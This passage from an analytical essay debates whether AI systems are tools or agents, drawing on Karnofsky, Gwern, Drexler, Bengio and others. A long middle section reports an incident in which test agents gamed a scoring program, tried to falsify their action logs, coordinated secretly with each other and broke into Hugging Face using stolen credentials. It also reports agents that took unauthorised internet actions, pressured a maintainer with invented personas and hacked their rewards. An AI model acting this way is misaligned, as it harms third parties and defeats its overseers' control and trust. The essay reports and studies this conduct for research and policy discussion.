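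Tallinn objected that a tool would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and did whatever it recommended. His example was a program that queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a powerful tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But he pointed out that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and he called making that connection "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

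### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. He accepted that an advisory system might be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe.

His most important criticism was that in the second step, choosing what to show the user is itself a form of optimisation, a search for whatever scores highest. A plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, and the system has to choose which to mention. If its designers tell it to give the user accurate beliefs, it has to predict how she will react to different explanations and pick the one with the best effect. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system gives him a prognosis so hopeless that he kills himself, which fulfils the prognosis and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

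Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes advice designed to get results from advice that only predicts what each action would lead to. The difference is easier to see in symbols, where E stands for the expected value:

- To get results, choose the message *m* that maximises E(*P* if the user sees *m*).
- To inform, report E(*P* if the user does *a*) for each action *a*.

Suppose a tunnel takes 20 minutes and a coast road takes 30. When drivers see the true times, 70 per cent take the tunnel and the rest take the coast road for the view, so the average journey is 23 minutes. If the route planner falsely shows the coast road as closed, everybody takes the tunnel and the average falls to 20. False information therefore helps a planner designed to shorten journeys meet its goal, but doesn't help one designed only to calculate and display both times.

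Drexler's distinction answers much of the criticism, but developers have to build the informative kind and keep it that way. He acknowledges that competition may favour advice that people like. A chatbot that cannot act outside the conversation can still learn to influence its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users, and said that training on their thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

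Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist can confirm from reading it that the protein will work. After a dozen good answers, users will probably trust the thirteenth. Checking such advice is the task that Bainbridge called impossible, but it is not always so hard. A laboratory can test the protein on cells, and a computer can check each line of a mathematical proof. Checking is hardest when the only real test is to carry out a plan that cannot be undone.

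Finally, he disputed that most software gives advice. A computer moves data around in its memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People notice the programs that display suggestions because those are the ones they look at. This counts against Karnofsky's claim about how software usually develops, but not his claim that a tool is possible.

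### Gwern's two arguments

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen developed the point about competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Gwern argues that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools, so people who start with tools will keep turning them into agents.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, then:

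speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose an insurer's software takes ten minutes to assess a claim and a person takes another ten to review it. Review is half the total, so *h* is 0.5. Software that is ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even software that takes no time at all can only double the speed. Meanwhile, the benefit of dropping the review keeps growing:

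| Software's time per claim | Total with review | Total without review | Speed gained by dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

The law limits how fast a single claim can be processed. An insurer with many claims can hire more reviewers to work at the same time, so it spends more on wages but doesn't lose business. Share traders can't do this, because an opportunity is gone before a person can read about it. Gwern mentions a case similar to the bottle factory, though it took minutes rather than months. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in some 45 minutes when its software went wrong.

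Whether review is worth keeping also depends on the mistakes it prevents. If review costs £5 per claim and catches a £2,000 error in one claim in 200, it saves an average of £10 per claim, which is more than it costs. If better software makes that error only once in 1,000 claims, the saving drops to £2 and the insurer has a reason to stop. A law that raised the cost of each error to £10,000 would bring the saving back to £10. The strength of the economic pressure towards agents therefore depends on how reliable the systems are and who pays for their errors.

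Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set that it contains:

best result for an agent ≥ best result for a tool

He states two assumptions: the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks. The proof also needs a measure of "best" that includes everything people care about. If the measure counts only finished tasks, an agent that finishes more of them but occasionally deletes a customer's records will rank higher. The proof compares the best possible systems, which training may not produce. In practice, an agent that can do everything a tool can may still be more likely to cause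 harm.

He gives more weight to the claim that acting improves thinking, because a system that can choose its own data learns faster. For example, if a glue starts to fail at one of 1,024 temperatures, a system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the exact point in ten tests. Ten evenly spaced tests chosen in advance would only narrow it to a range of about 93 temperatures.

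Karnofsky's tool could get the same benefit by telling a technician which temperature to try next. The technician would slow the process down, but that is the economic argument again. Many of Gwern's other examples happen inside the computation, such as deciding which part of a picture to examine or how long to keep calculating. These belong to Karnofsky's first step, so a tool can do them and remain a tool. They don't show that being able to send emails or spend money would make it smarter.

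Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between a program and its surroundings. When millions of drivers follow a route planner, for instance, its suggestions change the traffic it predicts. That is a good reason to study the effects of tools, but Karnofsky's distinction depends on whether a person can refuse the suggestion, and each of those drivers can.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anybody needs a single system that can do everything. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. He argues that together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could. Some of the services might be agents, but they would be products with limited jobs and would not drive progress themselves.

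A city that wanted a bridge might use one service to propose designs, another to test them under load, a third to estimate costs and a fourth to predict what residents would object to. Each service would stop after delivering its result. The city council would choose between the designs, and Drexler thinks this kind of oversight adds value, since the council is the customer and knows what it wants. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, even if it makes them automate the calculations.

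This weakens Gwern's economic argument when decisions are large and slow. A council that takes a year to approve a bridge loses little by spending another week comparing designs. The argument is weakened less in trading or cyber defence, where decisions are fast. Drexler also warns that bad actors could use the services, that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent, and that a collection of services might start to behave like an agent in ways nobody planned.

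He was only partly right about how AI would develop. He expected broad ability to come from combining focused components. Developers instead trained single models on a huge range of text, and the same model now translates, writes programs and gives medical advice. Companies do sell these models as services that other software uses for particular tasks, which is closer to what he described.

### How the forecasts turned out

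The chatbots of 2022 to 2024 resembled Karnofsky's tool. ChatGPT could explain a tax form or write a short program, then did nothing until the user typed again. On one reading, Karnofsky had been right when most people who worried about advanced AI were wrong. Language models acquired very broad abilities by learning to predict text, without anyone giving them a goal to pursue in the world, whereas Yudkowsky had argued, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that an AI would need goals even to decide how to think.

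The other reading is that the tools were only a stage on the way to agents. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly asked the model for a next step and carried it out. Auto-GPT was an example of Tallinn's master program, but with harmless aims. It often repeated steps without making progress, but the large companies soon built better versions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025. Developers also began to train models by rewarding success at multi-step tasks, and coding agents that work for hours have become ordinary products.

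Some people who reviewed the dispute in 2023 thought both sides had been wrong. In their view, AI had turned out to be more general than supporters of tools expected, and less like an agent than their opponents thought such a general system could be.

Separating Karnofsky's claims makes the two readings easier to reconcile. He was right that very capable AI could work as a tool, and for about two years he was also right that it would do so by default. He was wrong that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect a route planner to a car, since companies now run driverless taxis. He also expected people to write an intelligent program from an understanding of how intelligence works, but developers trained one instead.

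This last mistake affects Karnofsky's two steps. A language model writes advice and commands in the same way, and only the software around it turns a command into an action. A developer can still separate advising from acting, as he wanted, but anyone else with access to the model can reconnect them.

Gwern's economic forecast has been more accurate than anyone else's. The evidence for his argument about intelligence is mixed. Models became much better at mathematics when developers used rewards to train them to reason at length, which fits his view that choosing how to think improves thinking. But they could do this while producing only text. The move to agents also does not prove that it was inevitable, because few laws restricted the companies that made it.

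### Scientist AI and other current proposals

The best-known current design for capable AI without agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

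Bengio worries that chatbots learn by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes deceive each other. A Scientist AI would try to explain what people write rather than imitate it. If it read "this medicine is safe" on a manufacturer's website, it would treat the sentence as evidence that the manufacturer made this claim, and separately estimate whether the medicine was safe.

People could use such a system for research, or to check what an AI agent is about to do. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a water-treatment plant, and the rule is to block any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The system finds two theories of how the plant works:

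| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 10% | 20% |

The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent, so a rule based on averages would let the agent go ahead. A more cautious rule uses the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible. Here that is Theory B's 20 per cent, so the system blocks the action. Bengio and other colleagues analysed rules of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They proved that, under certain conditions, a cautious estimate is very unlikely to be lower than the true risk, and they tried the approach in a small simulated game where some choices cause an explosion.

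One of the conditions is that the theories the system considers include the true one. This is a reasonable assumption for a small game but doubtful for a water plant, let alone a whole economy. A practical system would also have to approximate the calculation with a neural network, which might be wrong in the unusual cases where people most need it. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to carry it out, with about $30 million in initial funding.

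Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Designers could have the system predict what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, which removes any incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. But the forecast may be wrong once people hear it.

A Scientist AI would have an advantage over a human reviewer in checking agents, because it could work at their speed. This would avoid the delay in the insurance example and some of Wiener's problem with fast machines. But people would still be running agents, and safety would depend on the checker. Someone would also have to define "serious harm" well enough for a machine to estimate it.

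The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the law should keep companies from building advanced AI agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but only in one narrow field. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot can be intelligent and general and still leave decisions to its user. Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools like these, but not systems with all three properties. He proposes legal limits on the computing power developers may use to train and run a model, and strict liability for companies whose systems combine the three.

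His proposal is a policy, so its success would depend on whether governments could agree on the limits and enforce them. Critics can point out that a country or company that ignored the limits might gain an advantage, which is Gwern's argument applied to nations. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable systems with the same amount of it.

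A more specific difficulty is that autonomy is easier to add to a model than intelligence or generality. Developers need enormous resources to make a model intelligent and general, but one programmer built Auto-GPT by adding a loop to somebody else's model. A limit on training would not distinguish a chatbot from a coding agent that uses the same model. Aguirre's liability rule could, because a company would pay more for harm caused by the agent than for the same harm caused by the chatbot.

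## Where the comparison fails when AI acts on its own

People now use AI agents for everyday work. Anthropic (2026) reports that a year earlier, most people who used its model Claude were having a conversation with it, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The third premise of the argument from past tools is that such systems resemble earlier technologies, including in leaving the direction to people. Testing this premise requires finding out how much work people hand over and who then performs each of Licklider's four functions.

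### How much people delegate to AI agents

METR estimates how long a task an AI model can manage. It finds out how long human experts take over a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *t* is the time an expert needs and *h* is the horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

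probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours, not that it can work unattended for eight hours. The model may finish or fail in a fraction of that time. Half is a low success rate for work that nobody checks. If each success is independent of the others, a model given three such tasks gets all three right only one time in eight.

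METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are that long. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. The original measurements also came mostly from software and research tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower for work that involves looking at a computer screen, partly because models' vision is poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

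The time horizon measures what a model can do, which may differ from what people ask it to do. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, separates conversations in which the user and the model work together from those in which the user hands the task over. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 per cent of conversations on its chat site as joint work and 45 per cent as handed over. The share of joint work was 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. On this evidence, people using the chat site were not handing over more than before.

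Claude decides more for itself in Claude Code, a product in which it writes and runs software and can do other work on a computer. The June edition of the index rates this on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in the chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they use Claude Code for different tasks. For example, the typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single request from a person.

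Most of this gap remains when Anthropic compares sessions that use the same model, so the product a person opens seems to matter more than the model. The ratings come from an automatic classifier and cover one company's customers, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. People also stayed involved in well-paid work. In the chat and office products, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third.

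Claude decided the most when people asked for apps, websites, games and presentations, and the least when they asked for calculations and translations, as Ashby's account of selection would predict.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research published an independent inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

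The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program to break into and names the weakness to use. To prove it succeeded, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it had switched off safeguards that its released products have, to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

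Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal system that all the agents could reach, and others replied. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test eventually used the system as a message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

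Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain small, obvious tests of this.

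The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used other people's login credentials to get into the company's systems and copied some private data and four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Agents in the test then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

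Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The difference is small, because an agent might want earlier attempts for either purpose, and in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test rather than to damage Hugging Face.

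Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a person. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that had considered it.

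The evidence about motives comes from text that a model writes before it acts, which may leave out what led to the action. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents overlooked a large amount of data on one occasion and invented differences between two datasets on another. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but no person could have finished in six days. The sequence of events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face documented separately, is therefore more reliable than the figures on motives.

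### How often AI agents exceed their task

We can't tell from a single incident how common such conduct is. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, described a smaller case from its own work in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people or organisations.

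| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate is about 8 per cent, but for Mythos 5 it is 21 per cent. The other models had no cases in 44 runs, but they may not be free of the problem. If their true rate were 7 per cent, 44 runs would produce no cases about one time in 24. The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

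In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several attempts nearly succeeded and failed because someone was careful.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the rate it measured does not apply to products on sale. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its models have in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

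Contact with other agents also mattered. Only a small share of the agents in OpenAI's test used the message board, but of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Testing agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate what they will do when they can communicate.

### Who performs the four functions

People take the initiative in starting a run. OpenAI's researchers launched the agents in July, just as a programmer starts a coding agent before she goes to bed. Once a run is under way, the agent can also decide to do something new. One agent suggested on the message board that they look for a way into Hugging Face, and others took up the idea. Nobody at OpenAI had suggested it. The Roman slave who managed a shop had a similar share of the initiative.

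The agent directs almost all of the work. An autopilot follows a course the crew has chosen, but a person who makes a single request for a blog post leaves most of the decisions to the agent. In July, some of the direction came from other agents. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because its user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

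The agent also does most of the integration, combining search results, error messages and earlier attempts to choose its next step. Someone using a basic chatbot does much of this herself, for example by running the code it suggests and pasting in the error. In July, the agents also combined their findings with each other's. People put the pieces together only afterwards, with a lot of help from AI.

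The criterion for success matters most for the argument from past tools. The claim that people directed earlier technologies was most plausible when it meant that a person decided what counted as success. OpenAI's staff did this in ExploitGym too, where success meant obtaining the flag through the named weakness. The agents instead worked to make the scoring program report a pass, so the staff's criterion did not govern their work.

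The standard an engineer builds into a steam governor is a length of linkage, which he can inspect. Developers have to give a language model its standard indirectly, through rewards. OpenAI found that an agent in training, told to recreate a piece of software, had copied the original and received a high reward. Elaborate attempts at cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI thinks that rewarding them may have made the model more inclined to cheat. The model could have learned its standard from what its developers rewarded instead of what they wanted.

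Some agents even gave up the chance to complete their own task so that others could learn from the result. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote that its own prospects might already be close to zero and that sacrifice was rational. Helping the group this way did not advance the goal the agents had been given. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to share work, and the helpfulness may have a similar origin. But the sacrifices are only modest evidence that AI agents have aims of their own, because many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose.

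On an ordinary task, people keep most of the initiative and set the criterion, while the agent takes over direction and integration. The relationship is roughly that of a master and a capable steward, and quite unlike that of a carpenter and a hammer. The third premise fails for direction even when the agent does exactly what its user hoped.

### Features of a tool that the agents lacked

A tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Somebody had to start OpenAI's agents, but some then worked for days on projects that nobody had requested. A project could also outlast the agent that began it. The agent that set up the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent later organised hundreds of others.

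The effects of a tool usually stay close to what its user does with it. A carpenter who misses the nail may dent the board she is working on, but nothing farther away. But when OpenAI's researchers started a test of AI agents on isolated computers, its effects reached another company's servers. The strength of the barriers around the agents limited those effects far more than anything the researchers did when they started the test.

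A tool normally fails because it has broken, worn out or met conditions it cannot handle. The agents failed OpenAI even though they worked very well. They divided the work, wrote instructions that others could follow and found previously unknown security flaws. Their persistence would have been welcome on a task that had a solution, and OpenAI says in its technical report that persistence is valuable.

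Some earlier technologies also lacked one or two of these features. An engine's governor regulates its speed without anyone operating it from moment to moment, and a fire set to burn stubble can spread to the farmer's barn. Slaves and sheepdogs lacked all three features, but it is hard to think of an earlier manufactured device that did.

### Replies from those who call AI a tool

Causing something to happen differs from directing it. A shipowner who hires a captain and sends him to sea is a cause of everything the captain does on the voyage, but doesn't direct any of it. Defenders of the tool view can rightly point out that people made every decision that led to the break-in. OpenAI trained the model, chose the tasks, switched off the safeguards and left a gap in its barriers. Those decisions bear on who is liable, but making them is not the same as directing the break-in. OpenAI itself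 takes the incident as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

A harder objection to answer is that the tests were badly set up, and that people should expect an accident when they run a powerful machine without safeguards and with the wrong settings. The impossible tasks rewarded cheating, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI says that its usual monitoring, which it had not applied to this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. AISI's instructions sometimes wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had also not told its agents what they must not do on the internet.

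These faults explain much of the trouble but not all of it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent exceeded its task even though it had the information it needed to finish properly. Impossible tasks are also common outside cybersecurity tests, because people often set them without noticing. An office worker might, for example, send a colleague a spreadsheet with a dead link. On 8 May, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it had no permission to access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried to break through the restriction but failed.

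Most runs stayed within bounds, including 112 of the 122 at AISI, which suggests that AI agents do not usually exceed their tasks. But even rare failures add up for a company that uses agents constantly. An agent that exceeded its task once in 1,000 runs would do so about ten times in 10,000. A single incident can also involve many agents, as in July, when one request for help drew in hundreds of others.

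Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected the break-in was a stunt to advertise the models' power. AI companies do benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and OpenAI supplied most of the records that the independent investigators used. But Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI was known to be involved, and a government institute found similar conduct in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and a company staging an advertisement would be unlikely to invent such failures.

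### "Faulty tool" or "disobedient agent"

Industrial machines have run out of control for as long as they have existed. Boilers burst, governors made engines surge, and Knight Capital's software lost a fortune in less than an hour. One can see the July agents as another faulty machine, and some people close to the case describe them in similar terms. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, though others would say the agents disobeyed.

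The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody blocks the machine. A runaway engine that meets a wall stops or keeps pushing at the same spot. OpenAI unintentionally tried something similar. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test using an earlier message board, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the shared system, which erased the messages. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

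Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently, and these systems did adapt. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one. But such a habit alone would not explain how the agents found a different way to build a message board.

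"Disobedient" is harder to justify than "agent". It fits many of the ExploitGym agents, whose instructions ruled out other methods and who wrote that the attack was out of scope. It fits AISI's agents less well, because nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and AISI cannot be certain when they realised the people were real. The word also suggests that a system has rejected its user's purpose, whereas most of these agents pursued a pass mark far too single-mindedly, at other people's expense.

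Thinking of AI as a faulty tool is more useful than thinking of it as an agent for predicting where trouble will start. It leads people to look for impossible tasks, missing safeguards and flawed training, all of which contributed to the break-in. A system with settled hostile aims would have no obvious reason to cause trouble mainly on tasks it could not complete, or to behave so much better with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions. Once trouble has started, though, it is more useful to think of the system as an agent, because someone who expects only a fault will repair the gap it used last time without assuming that it may look for another.

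CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's conduct and what people want from it, as much as a failure of security. It is adding stronger barriers and closer monitoring, as a factory would for a dangerous machine. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. The early July repairs dealt only with security, and the agents got around them within about a day of the restart.

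## What follows from calling AI a tool or an agent

People call an AI system a "tool" or an "agent" for reasons besides predicting what it will do. The word can influence what customers think they are buying, whom they blame when the system goes wrong and what engineers try to build. Some of the sharpest disagreement is between people who all fear that AI will take decisions away from humans.

### Harari and Margaryan

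Harari argues that AI is an agent by comparing it to a knife. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or commits murder, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" (quoted in Marr, 2026, *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant*). In an earlier interview on *The Daily Show*, he called AI the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people.

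Harari's claim that AI is the first tool to make decisions goes too far, since Watt's governor was already deciding how much steam to admit to an engine in 1788. The claim is stronger if it is about the range of decisions a machine can make. The knife in his comparison also seems more independent than most AI agents, because nobody has given it a task. A closer comparison would be a knife that works out for itself what to cut after somebody tells it to make lunch.

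In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) calls Harari's way of thinking wrong and increasingly dominant. She distinguishes three ways of presenting AI. People who present it as a competitor expect machines to displace humans, and she counts Harari among them. People who present it as a collaborator believe that humans and machines both have agency and can be partners. She objects that partners must have similar status and be able to intend things and take moral responsibility. She presents AI as an advanced tool, which people should use for their own purposes and keep firmly under their control.

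Margaryan defines agency much as Bandura did, by forethought and reflection on one's own conduct. On that definition, she has a good case that AI is not an agent. But the systems that broke into Hugging Face would probably also count as tools, and calling them tools would not have helped the staff trying to shut them out.

She also thinks that people who describe machines as agents take agency away from individuals and give it, in practice, to whoever designs and controls the machines. Harari calls AI an agent to warn people to guard their power while they still have it. Each could be right about different listeners. A legislator who hears that AI is an agent may want stricter rules, while an employee who hears it may conclude that her own judgement no longer counts.

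Someone can also reject the word "tool" without believing that AI has aims. The Norwegian political scientist Øyvind Bosnes Engen (2026) does so in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"). He argues that with a real tool, the quality of the result depends mainly on the user's skill. A beginner plays badly even on the best guitar. A radio may produce beautiful music at the press of a button, but the listener didn't play it. Engen compares people who become good at instructing AI to people who order services for a company. These buyers learn to write better specifications, but the contractor who does the work is not their tool.

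Engen understates the user's contribution. In Anand's experiment, skill at questioning and checking the model predicted who gained from it. In Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick describes an AI editor that he supplies with a style guide, a sample of the site's best articles and often the sources for the new article. He says the editor is useful because of this context, so a stranger with the same model would probably get less help. Engen's comparison fits better when someone asks for a finished text and accepts it.

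### What sellers gain from each word

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in Washington in October 2025 that everything people had made until then was a tool. He said Excel is a tool because people use it, but AI is "workers that can actually use tools". In a robotaxi, for example, an AI chauffeur uses the car.

*Jet Planes for the Mind* (O'Reilly, 2025) quotes the speech and explains its commercial appeal. Huang put the market for computing tools at about a trillion dollars. Employers spend many times that on wages. A firm that would pay £300 a year for an accounting program might pay £10,000 for a product it thinks can do the work of a £30,000 bookkeeper.

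The word "agent" has a similar appeal, and companies now apply it widely. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building AI agents. With the label so common, buyers can learn little from it about how much a product does by itself.

Companies use gentler language when the subject is jobs. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), an Anthropic spokesperson says that in most cases AI isn't replacing people but collaborating with them. A Salesforce executive says that people may not always be rowing the boat but are still "steering the ship". A seller can therefore tell a finance director that the product does a clerk's work while assuring the clerk that it will only help her. Calling a product "just a tool" can also make its user seem responsible for the results, since people don't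 usually blame the manufacturer when someone uses a sound knife in a stabbing.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, replies to Huang that complicated software has been a worker for decades. Amazon's website searches a catalogue of millions of items, uses other programs to calculate tax and take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse staff and drivers. He grants that AI handles unfamiliar situations better, but he worries about how calling AI a worker affects managers. He expects managers who think of AI as a worker to automate what the company already does, and those who think of it as a tool to have employees use it on new and harder problems.

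O'Reilly gives no evidence that the word has this effect, and the influence could run the other way, since a manager who already wants fewer staff has a reason to call AI a worker. O'Reilly also asked Claude which it was, and it replied that it never initiates anything and has no continuing purposes. He was impressed, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence because it depends on what the developers trained it to write.

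### Evidence that the words matter

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and had 11,790 usable answers after removing those that an AI had probably written. People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (about 10 per cent each), followed by a search engine, an assistant and a robot. Only 57 people compared it to a thief.

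The researchers measured how human-like each comparison was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "it is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counted as human-like. They also scored each answer for warmth and competence by comparing its wording with words that earlier research had linked to those qualities. Over the period, human-like comparisons became 34 per cent more common. The warmth score rose by 41 per cent, but the competence score fell by 8 per cent. More people compared AI to a friend or an assistant and fewer to a computer, while the share who chose "tool" did not change significantly.

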